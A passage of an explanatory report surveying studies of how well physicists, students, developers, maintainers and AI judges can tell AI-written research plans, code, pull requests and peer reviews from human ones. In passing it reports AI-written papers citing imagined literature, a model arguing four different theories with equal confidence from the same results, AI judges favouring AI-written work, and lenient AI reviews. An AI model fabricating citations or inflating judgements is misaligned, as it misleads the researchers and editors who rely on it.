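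*DEDICAITE*, in which academics judged texts by students and by ChatGPT, found a similar pattern. The academics recognised 72% of the human texts and 58% of the AI texts, for a d′ of about 0.8. In both studies the judges leaned slightly towards "human" and could separate the texts to some extent, but their judgement of any single text would be unreliable. When one of Fiedler and Döpke's lecturers called an excerpt AI, the odds that AI had written it rose by a factor of only 57/36, or about 1.6.

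### Judges who did well

The four physicists in Liu and colleagues' study had a d′ of about 1.4, even though the design removed several easy cues. An expert supplied a title, background and goal for each of eight projects. A graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic then wrote a one-page plan, and ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote one from the same material. All the plans followed one template, with at most five steps and under 300 words of methodology. Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT correct the spelling and grammar of the human plans so that mistakes would not reveal their origin. They used each AI plan as generated, without choosing among several attempts.

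The physicists suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", had no citations, proposed a timeline in round numbers or included irrelevant methods. They thought specific citations, odd jargon such as "donuts" and references to particular instruments suggested a human author. They applied these cues inconsistently, and sometimes one reviewer thought a feature suggested a human author while another thought it suggested AI.

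The four reviewers' individual accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%, on a set where always answering "AI" would have scored 75%. Because there were so few reviewers and their scores varied so widely, the 95% interval for the average physicist's accuracy runs from the high 50s to the high 90s. The four had also co-written the study, so they may have known more than an ordinary grant reviewer about how the plans were produced. Their results show that some physicists can recognise such plans, but not what share can.

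Liu and colleagues gave the same 32 plans to AI judges. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro classified every plan correctly, citing much the same cues as the physicists but applying them consistently. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised all eight human plans but only 67% of the AI plans, which Liu and colleagues describe as worse than the physicists' rate. However, it had no false alarms, so its d′ is about 2, higher than the physicists'. It missed many AI plans because it was biased towards answering "human".

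A perfect score on 32 plans is limited evidence that a judge rarely mistakes human plans for AI-written ones, because only eight of the plans were human. A judge who wrongly flags 30% of human plans would still have about a 6% chance of classifying all eight correctly. Liu and colleagues caution against treating the result as proof of reliable detection in general. Older models have done much worse at such tasks. In *Can ChatGPT Recognize Its Own Writing in Scientific Abstracts?*, ChatGPT-4.0 misclassified nearly half of 200 abstracts, and its verdicts often changed when it judged them again.

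The strongest result for a human judge comes from *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas, 2026). They took 76 published linguistics articles and had four models write new introductions for them. Each model received the rest of the article and details of the works cited in the original introduction. They then analysed how each introduction built its argument, using a standard scheme by the linguist John Swales. In this scheme, an introduction can make three "moves": establishing the topic's importance and reviewing earlier work, pointing to a gap or question, and presenting the new study as the answer.

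The AI introductions almost always made all three moves in Swales' scheme, whereas 28% of the human introductions left out at least one. Some researchers opened by announcing their own study, which none of the 608 AI introductions did. Asking the models to plan with the scheme made their introductions even more uniform, although the instructions allowed the moves in any order.

After reading a guide to the scheme and a summary of how human and AI introductions tended to differ, a student researcher from outside the project then read 60 original introductions and 60 that Claude Opus 4.8 had written for the same papers. The student read them one at a time, in an order that kept the two versions of each paper well apart. The student correctly classified 54 of the 60 human introductions and 54 of the 60 AI ones, for a d′ of about 2.6. The student identified all 30 of the AI introductions planned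 with the scheme and 24 of the 30 written without it. The student cited the structure of the argument as a reason for 118 of the 120 verdicts. Coloured labels marking the moves made no difference, perhaps because the student was already working out the moves unaided.

The 120 answers measure one student's accuracy fairly precisely, with a 95% interval of about 83% to 94% if the answers were independent. They don't show how much other readers would differ. The summary was also based on all 76 articles, including the 60 used in the test, so the student knew in advance which patterns separated these texts. A fairer test would use introductions from other articles, preferably from another field.

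The table compares the panels with both rates available. For judges with a rate of 0% or 100%, the calculation adds half a hit and half a false alarm to the counts, and one text of each kind to the totals. The resulting values depend heavily on this correction because the set contained only eight human plans.

| Judges | Texts | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 urologists, Hack and colleagues | Abstracts | 49.3% | 37.6% | 0.3 |
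| 63 lecturers, Fiedler and Döpke | Thesis-like excerpts | 57% | 36% | 0.5 |
| Academics, *DEDICAITE* | Student-level texts | 58% | 28% | 0.8 |
| 4 physicists, Liu and colleagues | One-page plans | 79% | 28% | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, same study | One-page plans | 67% | 0% | About 2.0 |
| 1 briefed student, Sadallah and colleagues | Introductions | 90% | 10% | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, Liu and colleagues | One-page plans | 100% | 0% | About 3.6 |

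The student's success is compatible with the failure of Jain's surgeons, who may have missed or misread signs of AI authorship that were present in the texts. Neither result shows how well a typical expert can tell AI-written texts from human ones.

The successful judges sometimes relied on cues other than weaknesses in the AI texts. The student often recognised human work because it departed from the textbook structure, for example by omitting the research gap from the introduction, which does not make an introduction better. The physicists' cues were more mixed and included both flaws in the plan, such as a lack of citations or an irrelevant method, and tidy prose, which is not a flaw.

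### Quality ratings without a question about origin

Some researchers compare AI papers with human ones without asking anyone to guess who wrote them. In *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this with papers from an AI scientist system they had built for medical AI research. Ten experts, each with more than five years of experience as a first author in the field, rated 20 papers, all on recognising diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The system had produced five of them. Wu and colleagues chose the other 15 from human papers at the MICCAI, BIBM and ISBI conferences, favouring highly cited ones. They removed the original fonts and layouts to hide where the papers came from.

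The experts scored each paper from 1 to 5 for novelty, coherence, clarity, reproducibility and the coverage of its experiments. Wu and colleagues report broadly similar scores for AI and human papers, but single out coverage, where the AI papers scored 3.44 and the human papers 3.68, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Five AI papers on one problem are too few to establish that the two groups are equally good. Experts in the field may also have recognised highly cited papers on such a popular problem, in which case they were not judging those papers blind.

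These ratings don't show whether the experts could have identified the AI papers. The experts might have recognized all five and scored them on their merits, as the physicists' results suggest is possible. The ratings are still more relevant to research ability in one respect. Wu and colleagues' system also carried out the research, whereas the urologists, the physicists and the linguistics student all judged texts for which humans had supplied the underlying study or idea. However, Wu and colleagues' experts rated only the finished papers. The team also acknowledges that the method its system produced did not match the best existing ones.

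They also used an AI reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which gave the system's papers an average of 4.60 out of 10. The human papers averaged 4.86 for MICCAI, 4.06 for BIBM and 3.74 for ISBI. The system's apparent lead over the BIBM and ISBI papers could be due to the reviewer favoring AI-written work, as AI judges did in the physics trial. In that trial, Claude Opus 4.8 gave AI plans an average of 4.47 out of 5 and human plans 3.59, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro showed a similar gap, while the physicists rated the two groups almost equally. Liu and colleagues found the same preference when an AI judge scored the plans before considering their origin.

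The physicists' equal average ratings also need careful interpretation, because the results differed greatly between projects. They preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, and the AI plans did best where the human plan was weak. In one project on gravitational waves, the human plan scored only 2.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the AI plans' advantage over it. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since a lower human score increases the advantage. But the result still shows how much AI's apparent performance depends on the effort that a few students and postdocs put into one-page plans.

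### The mass-produced finance papers

People sometimes claim that AI papers are indistinguishable from human ones without testing whether readers can tell them apart. Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work* announces a study by two finance professors and calls the study's AI-written papers "nearly indistinguishable" from human research. It describes how the professors produced the papers but mentions no trial in which readers judged who had written them.

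Novy-Marx and Velikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, first used conventional data mining to search company accounts for patterns that might predict stock returns, and found more than 30,000 candidates. After testing these and comparing them with over 200 patterns other researchers had documented, they kept 95. A website Velikov had built turned each analysis into a standard report that lacked only an explanation of why the pattern might exist. Claude Opus 4.1 then named each pattern and wrote four papers about it, each with a different theory. The whole run took about 12 hours and produced 380 papers.

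The abstract of *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* presents the hundreds of complete papers as the demonstration that the process works. They show that the process can produce papers in bulk, but not that specialists would mistake them for human work. Velikov's description in the Penn State announcement, "plausible-looking scientific papers", is more modest than the announcement's headline. An earlier version of the study, *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2025), acknowledged that some citations referred to imagined literature. A referee who looked up these citations could easily have identified the papers that contained them.

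Even a successful discrimination test would have shown little about whether the model could do this research. Novy-Marx and Velikov had chosen the question, designed the statistical tests and built the software that ran them. The model supplied explanations for results it had already seen, which is known as HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known). For each pattern, it wrote four papers that argued with equal confidence for four different theories from the same results. A specialist who read only one of them might find its theory convincing, so a test with one paper at a time would not reveal this. Novy-Marx and Velikov present their experiment partly as a warning about HARKing on an industrial scale.

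### Differences in design that could explain the results

The trials differ in so many ways that comparing any two of them can't isolate the cause of a difference in their results. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) describes the same problem in the wider literature, where studies differ in purpose, genre, participants, presentation, language and AI model.

Neither text length nor model age alone explains the pattern. Longer texts should give judges more evidence, yet Jain's surgeons did poorly with manuscripts of about 2,500 words, while the physicists did well with single pages. Newer models should be harder to detect, yet the student recognised most of the introductions by Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model than ChatGPT-4, whose manuscripts fooled the surgeons. If length and model age matter, other differences must have outweighed them here.

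The judges' preparation is one such difference. The student had a list of patterns to look for. Judges may also differ in how much experience they have with AI text, whether they have been warned that AI wrote some of the texts, and how many AI texts they expect.

The way the texts were presented may also matter. The physicists received all 32 plans together, with four plans for each project under the same title, so they could compare the four and look for the odd one out. This is easier than judging a plan alone. Seeing the plans together may also explain why one physicist let earlier verdicts affect a later one. The student saw introductions one at a time, with the two versions of each paper at least 20 places apart, and so could not easily compare them.

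The models also worked from different amounts of human material. In the urology trial they summarised a finished paper, which could supply the specific details. In the physics trial they had only a title, a background and a goal, so they had to supply the details themselves. Several of the physicists' cues, such as missing citations and irrelevant tools, concerned those details. A model may therefore be easier to recognise when it contributes more of the content. If so, the texts that are hardest to detect would reveal the least about its research ability. To test this, researchers would need to vary the amount of source material while keeping the judges and the topic the same.

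Accuracy can depend on the judge. On the same 32 physics plans, with the same template and instructions, it ranged from 59% for the least accurate physicist to 100% for the best AI judges.

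## Experiments on telling AI-written code and peer reviews from human ones

Researchers also write code for their experiments and review each other's papers, and AI now does a good deal of both. Judges can run code, unlike prose, so they can test part of its quality instead of relying on impressions. A peer review is itself an expert judgement, and its faults may become clear only when someone compares it with the paper or with other reviews.

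### Short functions

In *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2024) asked 44 software developers to tell functions written by GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, from functions written by humans. A function is a named block of code that does one job. They ran the test in April 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. They took human-written functions and their descriptions from public projects, then had GPT-3.5 write a function from each description. Every developer had three to five years' experience and judged ten functions of each kind, in either Python or Java, with the comments removed.

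Accuracy averaged 50% for Python and 49.75% for Java. The developers called 58.86% of the ChatGPT functions human, so their hit rate was 41.14%. Their false-alarm rate was 41.59%. Therefore

d′ = z(0.4114) − z(0.4159) ≈ −0.224 + 0.212 ≈ −0.01

The developers answered "human" slightly more often than "AI" and could not tell the two kinds of code apart at all. Unlike most such trials, this one is large enough to support a claim that the judges were close to chance. If answers from the same developer have a correlation of 0.05, the 880 answers carry as much information as about 450 independent ones, and the 90% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 46% to 54%. However, everyone who judged a given language saw the same 20 functions, so the result is more certain for the 40 functions tested than for code in general.

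In the full collection of more than 500,000 pairs, ChatGPT's Python functions averaged about 8 lines and the human ones 14, and ChatGPT's function names were longer. Some developers mentioned long names and simple operations as signs of ChatGPT. Part of the difference came from the study's design, because GPT-3.5 was not given the projects that the human code belonged to. In about 14% of the examples that Xu, Ni and colleagues inspected, the model wrote only a skeleton for someone else to fill in.

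They also trained a detector, CodeGPTSensor, on most of the collection and tested it on the rest. The table compares it with the developers and with ZeroGPT, a commercial detector designed for prose. The detectors' rates are for code without comments. The false-alarm rates were calculated from the published accuracy and hit rates.

| Judge | Code | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
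| 44 developers | Python and Java | 41.1% | 41.6% | About 0 |
| ZeroGPT | Python | 10.8% | 6.2% | 0.3 |
| ZeroGPT | Java | 24.8% | 11.4% | 0.5 |
| CodeGPTSensor | Python | 97.5% | 2.9% | 3.9 |
| CodeGPTSensor | Java | 96.8% | 4.0% | 3.6 |

The code contained ample evidence of its origin, so the developers failed because they did not recognize it. Training on the right examples accounted for most of the difference in accuracy. A detector built for prose was right 50% of the time on Python functions, but about 95% of the time after Xu, Ni and colleagues trained it on their collection. GPT-4, without this training, classified 198 of 200 samples as human-written. The developers had no training either, and might have improved with feedback.

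Detectors may rely on evidence that has little to do with programming ability. In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) trained simple statistical models on 500,000 code samples and tested them on another 100,000. They report an AUC of 0.995, which means a 99.5% chance of rating a random AI sample as more AI-like than a random human one. Guessing would give 50%. The most useful features included the average indentation of a line and the share of blank lines, both of which an automatic formatter can change without affecting what the program does. A developer who ignores whitespace and concentrates on what the code does might be a better judge of code than these models and still do worse on this test.

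Detectors trained on AI-written code can still recognise code that newer models write from scratch. In *From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one model summarised a human file as a specification, and another, such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6, wrote a new file from the specification alone. The best of the existing detectors retrained on such files reached an AUC of about 0.95. Its AUC fell to between 0.57 and 0.65 when AI had only filled gaps in a human file or revised parts of it. The surrounding human code dilutes the evidence, and a model that can see that code also adopts its naming and layout. General-purpose statistical detectors, which had no training on such files, did no better than chance overall.

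### Commits and pull requests

In practice, programmers usually judge *commits*, which are saved sets of changes to a project, and *pull requests*, which are proposals to add changes to it. They rarely judge isolated functions. Maintainers decide whether to *merge* a pull request, or accept it into the main code. There appears to be no published trial in which developers try to tell whether a person or a current model wrote a whole pull request.

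The closest large study, *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested detectors. It collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects and hid the signatures that coding agents, such as Claude Code, usually leave. The best detector had an AUC of 0.859, or a d′ of about 1.5 on the usual bell-curve assumptions. Most of the evidence was in the size of the change and the message describing it. In the typical project, the median message was 73 words long for Claude Code and 10 for humans. From the code changes alone, the AUC was 0.716, or a d′ of about 0.8.

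Agents had signed only 5.9% of the commits in the test, so even for the best detector, two-thirds of the commits it flagged were false alarms. The labels are also uncertain because Horikawa and colleagues had to count every unsigned commit as human. They describe a pull request that changed 95 files in an open-source media player. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor replied that AI had only helped with autocompletion. The record doesn't show who was right, so judgements like this maintainer's can't be used to calculate a hit rate.

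Reviewers say they treat a pull request differently when they believe AI wrote it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones and 61.1% said they required more evidence. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, but only 19.4% would block a human one. These figures are self-reported. In an experiment that Rahman and colleagues cite, researchers told 385 developers that either a human or an AI had written a piece of code, and the label had no statistically supported effect on whether they accepted it. An older experiment, in which students judged code from an automated repair tool, did find a small bias against the machine label. A comparison of human and AI code should therefore hide the code's origin from the judges, even if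 they only assess its quality.

### METR's blinded merge decisions

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported a study that did hide whether code came from an AI or a human. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems that users had reported in open-source projects. An AI agent tries to fix each problem, and automated tests check whether the fix works. METR wanted to know how many of the passing fixes would satisfy the people who run the projects.

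Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 human fixes for the same problems, all of which the projects had already merged. METR told the maintainers that some pull requests were by humans but not which ones. The maintainers accepted each one or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated its progress towards a version they could merge. The main analysis uses the reviews of AI fixes that had passed the automated grader and counts all other AI fixes as rejections.

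The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had originally merged all of them. METR used this figure as a baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it to adjust for how strict and inconsistent the maintainers were. A model with a raw rate of 34% would get a corrected score of 34/68, or 50%. Because the human sample is small, the 95% interval for the baseline is wide, at about 54% to 80%, and the corrected score in this example could be anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's published error margins do not include this uncertainty.

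Before the correction, maintainers accepted between a third and a half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests, depending on the model. METR concludes that even after the correction, maintainers would reject about half of such fixes. Averaged over all problems, the models' corrected scores were 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the fixes than when the automated grader did. The difference persisted when METR counted a fix as successful if it was more than 80% of the way to a version the maintainer would merge.

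METR sorted the rejections into three main groups. Some fixes did not solve the reported problem or had bugs of their own. Others solved it but broke something else in the project. The rest worked but were poor code, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 had almost the same acceptance rate as its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due only to code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Anthropic models in this respect.

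Asking maintainers whether AI or a human wrote each fix could easily have missed this gap. The human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average, which leaves little room for a recognisable style. A bug is enough reason to reject a fix, but it is only weak evidence that AI wrote it, because humans write bugs too. The question also affects how people read. Someone looking for signs of AI may stop at the variable names, but deciding whether to merge a fix requires working out what it does.

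The merge decisions can also serve as crude guesses about whether AI or a human wrote the code. If a judge guessed "AI" whenever a maintainer rejected a fix, the hit rate would be 50% to 67%, depending on the model, and the false-alarm rate would be 32%. This gives a d′ of about 0.5 to 0.9, so quality decisions alone would separate AI fixes from human ones somewhat. The developers in the 2023 study had a d′ of about zero when they tried to identify the author directly, although the code, models and judges were all different.

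The blinding was imperfect. METR acknowledges that the maintainers might have recognised human fixes already in their projects or noticed habits typical of AI. If so, distrust of AI could account for part of the gap, but this can't be checked because the study did not ask the maintainers to guess whether a human or an AI wrote the code. Asking this after each decision would have shown how the same experts judged both the origin and the quality of the same code.

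The lack of revision matters more for what the study shows about ability. Human developers usually revise their changes after reviewers comment. The study compared the AI agents' first attempts, made without feedback, with the human fixes that the projects finally merged, after any such comments. If maintainers accepted 34% of AI fixes at once and one round of comments repaired half of the rest, the acceptance rate would rise to 67%, about the same as the human baseline. Nobody tested whether the agents could make these repairs, and they would be more likely to correct a breach of naming conventions than a fix that misunderstood the problem.

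METR's result concerns how much passing a test shows about usefulness. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of producing acceptable code. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and the newest model in the study is now more than a year old.

### Whether people recognise AI-written reviews

No blinded trial appears to have measured how often authors, editors or other reviewers recognise AI-written peer reviews. The nearest figures come from public complaints at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), Baumann, Pei and colleagues searched 159,775 author comments on ICLR 2026 submissions and found 58 cases in which authors accused a particular review of being AI-written. Pangram's AI-text detector, EditLens, classified 50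 of the 58 reviews as fully AI-generated and two as fully human.

EditLens labeled 21% of all reviews at the conference fully AI-generated, so the odds of that label were about 24 times higher for an accused review. The accusers were not choosing at random. They often cited solid evidence, such as references to papers that don't exist, and in one case the reviewer admitted to using ChatGPT. In the eight cases where EditLens did not label the review fully AI-generated, the accusers had offered only vague suspicions.

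The complaints suggest that authors are usually right when they are sure enough to complain in public, but they don't show how often an author would recognise an AI review if asked. Public accusations covered only 50 of the 15,899 reviews that the detector classified as fully AI-generated, or 0.3%. Many authors probably kept their suspicions to themselves, since they had little to gain by antagonising a reviewer.

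AI reviews are much easier to recognise in bulk than one at a time, because an author who receives only one can't see which phrases are repeated across reviews. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 ICLR papers and found that the models reused whole phrases. "How does the method handle" appeared in 21.7% of Claude's reviews. In the reviews from the real conference that EditLens had flagged, the most common phrase appeared in just 0.8%. Real reviewers use different models and instructions, so an experiment that generates every review the same way may make AI reviews look easier to detect than they are.

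AI reviewers also repeat each other's criticisms more often than human reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists examined human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 3.4% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a human and an AI and 20.9% for two AI reviewers. A single AI review among human ones would therefore not stand out for its criticisms, but three AI reviewers would agree suspiciously often. Of the criticisms that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct.

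*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector based on this tendency. It has several AI models review the same paper and checks how closely their points match those in the suspect review. It misclassified fewer than 3.5% of human reviews that AI had polished as AI-generated. An author could do something similar by asking a few chatbots to review the paper. A trial that measured authors' accuracy with and without these comparisons would show whether they miss AI reviews because the evidence is absent or because they have nothing to compare the reviews with.

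### The estimate for ICLR 2026

The 21% figure comes from *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), which Pangram published after an ICLR participant offered a bounty for such an analysis. Emi downloaded all the reviews, which ICLR makes public, and ran EditLens on them. The detector sorts texts into five categories, from fully human through three levels of AI editing to fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half of all the reviews.

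As a check, Emi ran the detector on reviews from ICLR 2022, written before ChatGPT existed. It classified none of them as fully AI-generated and only about one in 10,000 as heavily AI-edited. Pangram sells the detector, but this is a good check. Mistakes about purely human writing can't explain the estimate, because even a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would account for only about 76 of the flagged reviews in 2026.

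The check is less informative about reviews in which a human formed the opinion and AI wrote it up, since there were none in 2022. *PeerReveal* (2026) tested whether detectors could tell fully AI-generated reviews from a human group that included human reviews reworded by AI. EditLens had an AUC of only 0.73. With a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of the human group, it caught about one in 900 of the AI-generated reviews. (*PeerReveal* also introduces a competing detector, which did much better.) The 21% is therefore a better estimate of the share of reviews that AI worded than of the share whose opinions it supplied.

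Emi argues that reviewers were using AI to judge papers, as well as to word their reviews, because reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores and rewording alone should leave scores unchanged. This is reasonable evidence, but reviewers who rely on AI may differ in other ways that affect their scores, such as having less time or less experience with the topic.

ICLR's organisers ran two detectors on every review and told the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee each paper's reviews, which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The chairs weighed this along with other signs of a poor review. The organisers did not want to punish reviewers who had used AI for the writing but whose judgements were sound, so they treated a flag as a reason to look more closely at the review's quality.

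### Effects on scores

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) measured how AI-assisted reviews affected scores at ICLR in 2024 and 2025. The study used word frequencies to estimate how much of each paper and review AI had written, and counted a text as AI-assisted if the estimate was above 15%. After adjusting for research area, it found that AI-assisted reviews scored papers without AI assistance 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, on a scale that goes up to 10. For AI-assisted papers, the difference was 0.63 points.

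After accounting for the quality of the papers, Sharma and colleagues found that the larger bonus could be explained without favouritism towards AI writing. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient to weak papers of every kind, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak. They also generated reviews entirely with AI, and the scores were too close together to separate good papers from bad ones. Humans who used AI as an aid largely avoided this problem.

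Most discrimination tests would miss an AI reviewer's failure to separate good papers from bad ones. A lenient review of a weak paper can read exactly like one from a generous human reviewer, and the failure only appears across many reviews. An author trying to identify who wrote a single review can't tell from it whether the score reflects the paper's quality.

Leniency can also affect decisions. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) compared pairs of ICLR 2024 papers with similar topics and scores, where only one paper in each pair had received an AI-assisted review. The paper with the AI-assisted review was 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted on average, and 4.9 points more likely if its scores were borderline. These estimates assume that the papers in each pair did not differ in any other way that affected acceptance.

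At ICLR 2026, scores from reviews that the detector considered fully AI-generated predicted the final decision less well than scores from other reviews. Among papers with both kinds of review, Baumann and colleagues found that the average score from the AI reviews predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.71, against 0.82 for the other reviews. Part of this gap arises because most papers had fewer AI reviews to average. Among papers with at least two of each kind, the AUC was 0.75 for the AI reviews and 0.80 for the others. The area chairs who recommended the decisions also knew which reviews both of the organisers' detectors had flagged, and may have given them less weight. The remaining gap is therefore weak evidence that AI reviewers judged the papers less well.

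### Labelled AI reviews at AAAI-26

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI-26, another large AI conference, gave all 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review in addition to the human ones. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering areas such as correctness and experiments. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work, and it criticised and revised its own draft. It gave no score or recommendation. The full set of reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under a dollar per paper.

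Authors, reviewers and senior committee members could then rate individual reviews by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The organisers received 5,834 responses. AI reviews scored better than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest leads for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points that the respondent had not considered (0.61). On the other three, respondents thought AI reviews were more likely than human ones to dwell on minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions.

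Among reviewers and committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Biswas and colleagues take this to mean that AI and human reviews complement each other.

The survey has some weaknesses. People chose whether to respond, and authors supplied about two thirds of the responses on human reviews but less than a third of those on AI reviews. Authors also preferred AI reviews more strongly than any other group did. Only the human reviews came with scores, so authors may have been less annoyed by an AI reviewer that could not recommend rejection.

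A survey of this kind could not show that AI reviews were indistinguishable from human ones, because every respondent knew which review was by AI and nobody had to judge who wrote it. The label may also have lowered some ratings, because respondents distrusted AI, and raised others, because respondents were impressed that a machine could write a review at all. More than half said that the reviews showed capabilities beyond what they had expected from AI.

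The preference, if anything, suggests that people could tell the reviews apart. If AI reviews are noticeably more thorough, find more technical errors and spend more time on trivial ones, an experienced reader could use those differences to identify them. To test this, the organisers could give some readers the same reviews without labels or revealing formatting, and ask them to rate each review before guessing whether a human or an AI wrote it. AI reviewers might then fail the origin test partly because they were better than humans at finding errors.

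## How a judge's expertise and the length of the sample change accuracy

Judges in these trials can be experts in three ways. A urologist knows whether a claim about the bladder is plausible, an experienced referee knows how to check whether the data support a conclusion, and someone who edits chatbot drafts every day knows how chatbots write. Exposure to AI text seems to matter most for telling whether a person or an AI wrote something, but researchers usually choose judges for their knowledge of the subject or their reviewing experience, and rarely measure how much AI text they have read.

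### Knowledge of the subject and skill in reviewing

Subject knowledge can help, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. Ramos lists a trial in which five medical professionals read reports on spinal scans and were right 78% of the time. Non-specialists had the most trouble. In another trial on the list, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists showed no significant ability to tell AI answers to newspaper readers' mental health questions from answers by human experts.

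Reviewing experience also predicts accuracy poorly, judging by three trials that used personal statements for clinical training applications. Eight spine surgeons could not distinguish AI statements from human ones, and 17 members of medical school admissions committees were right 56% of the time. But the two raters who scored 97% and 99% were also reading personal statements, for a physical therapy programme. All three panels did similar reviewing, so the gap probably comes from something else, such as how the researchers generated the statements or how much AI text the raters had already read. The two raters also almost always agreed, which may mean their batch of statements was easy.

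Studies of teachers found similar results. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* describes a comparison of novice and experienced teachers reading essays by learners of English. The experienced teachers did slightly better on good essays but failed on weak ones, perhaps because they did not expect an AI to write badly. *Looks like google to me* found that college instructors of Spanish were very good at recognising machine translation in their students' writing, but that years of teaching made no significant difference.

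### Long exposure to AI text

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) studied exposure in the most detail. It used 150 non-fiction articles from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*, along with an AI-written counterpart to each one with the same title and a similar length. The articles averaged between about 600 and 800 words, and judges read them in five rounds of 60, half human and half AI. For each article, judges gave a verdict, a confidence score from 1 to 5 and a paragraph of explanation. They received no feedback on whether their verdicts were correct.

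Five freelancers judged the first round. Four had never used chatbots for writing or had hardly used them at all. They labelled 56.7% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human articles as AI-written, for a d′ of about 0.1, yet their average confidence was 4.03. The fifth edited AI text daily and made only two mistakes. Russell and colleagues then recruited ten more people who often used chatbots and had worked as writers or editors. They tested them on five of the hardest articles, gave the rest of the round to those who got at least four right, and kept anyone who scored 90% or more. Four of the ten qualified and joined the fifth freelancer to make up the study's five experts.

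Six of the ten recruits failed this screening, so the results describe a selected group and not everyone who uses chatbots a lot. Russell and colleagues also chose the experts for their first-round scores, which inflates those scores and makes the later rounds a fairer measure.

| Author of the AI articles | Average hit rate | Average false-alarm rate | Lowest individual hit rate | Hit rate of the majority vote |
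|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (selection round) | 92.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% | 80.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 94.7% | 4.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 79.3% | 3.3% | 16.7% | 96.7% |
| o1-pro, written to evade detection | 74.0% | 7.3% | 0% | 100% |

Over the four later rounds the experts averaged 85.5% hits and about 6% false alarms, still a d′ of roughly 2.6. Most of the drop in the last two rounds came from one expert, who took contractions and slang as signs of a human author when o1-pro used plenty of both. The other four experts each caught at least 86.7% of the AI articles in both rounds.

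The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations, including words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They mentioned sentence structure in 35.9%, grammar and punctuation in 24.8%, originality in 23.7% and the quality of quotations in 22.3%. The non-experts looked at some of the same features but drew the wrong conclusions. They attributed any fancy word to AI and expected humans to write more grammatically than AI, although human writers make more mistakes.

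Almost all of these clues concern how an article was written. Russell and colleagues chose articles that need no specialist knowledge, and they make no claims about scientific papers. They did not examine factual accuracy, because it did not seem to be an important clue for their judges. An editor with this skill might recognise an AI-written physics paper by its adjectives without being able to follow the derivation, and a physicist who found an error in the derivation might not realise that AI wrote the paper. The experts' success therefore shows that the AI articles were clearly recognisable as AI-written, but it is weak evidence of how good their content was.

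Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, also chose judges who worked with language models. The nineteen researchers and practitioners each read texts in their native language, with nine languages covered in total, and averaged 87.6% accuracy. Two of the tasks involved academic writing. In one, an undergraduate who had experience detecting AI text, but was not an author or editor, saw pairs of peer reviews, one human and one AI, and picked out the human one 99.8% of the time. In the other, a judge read Russian academic summaries one at a time and was right 80% of the time.

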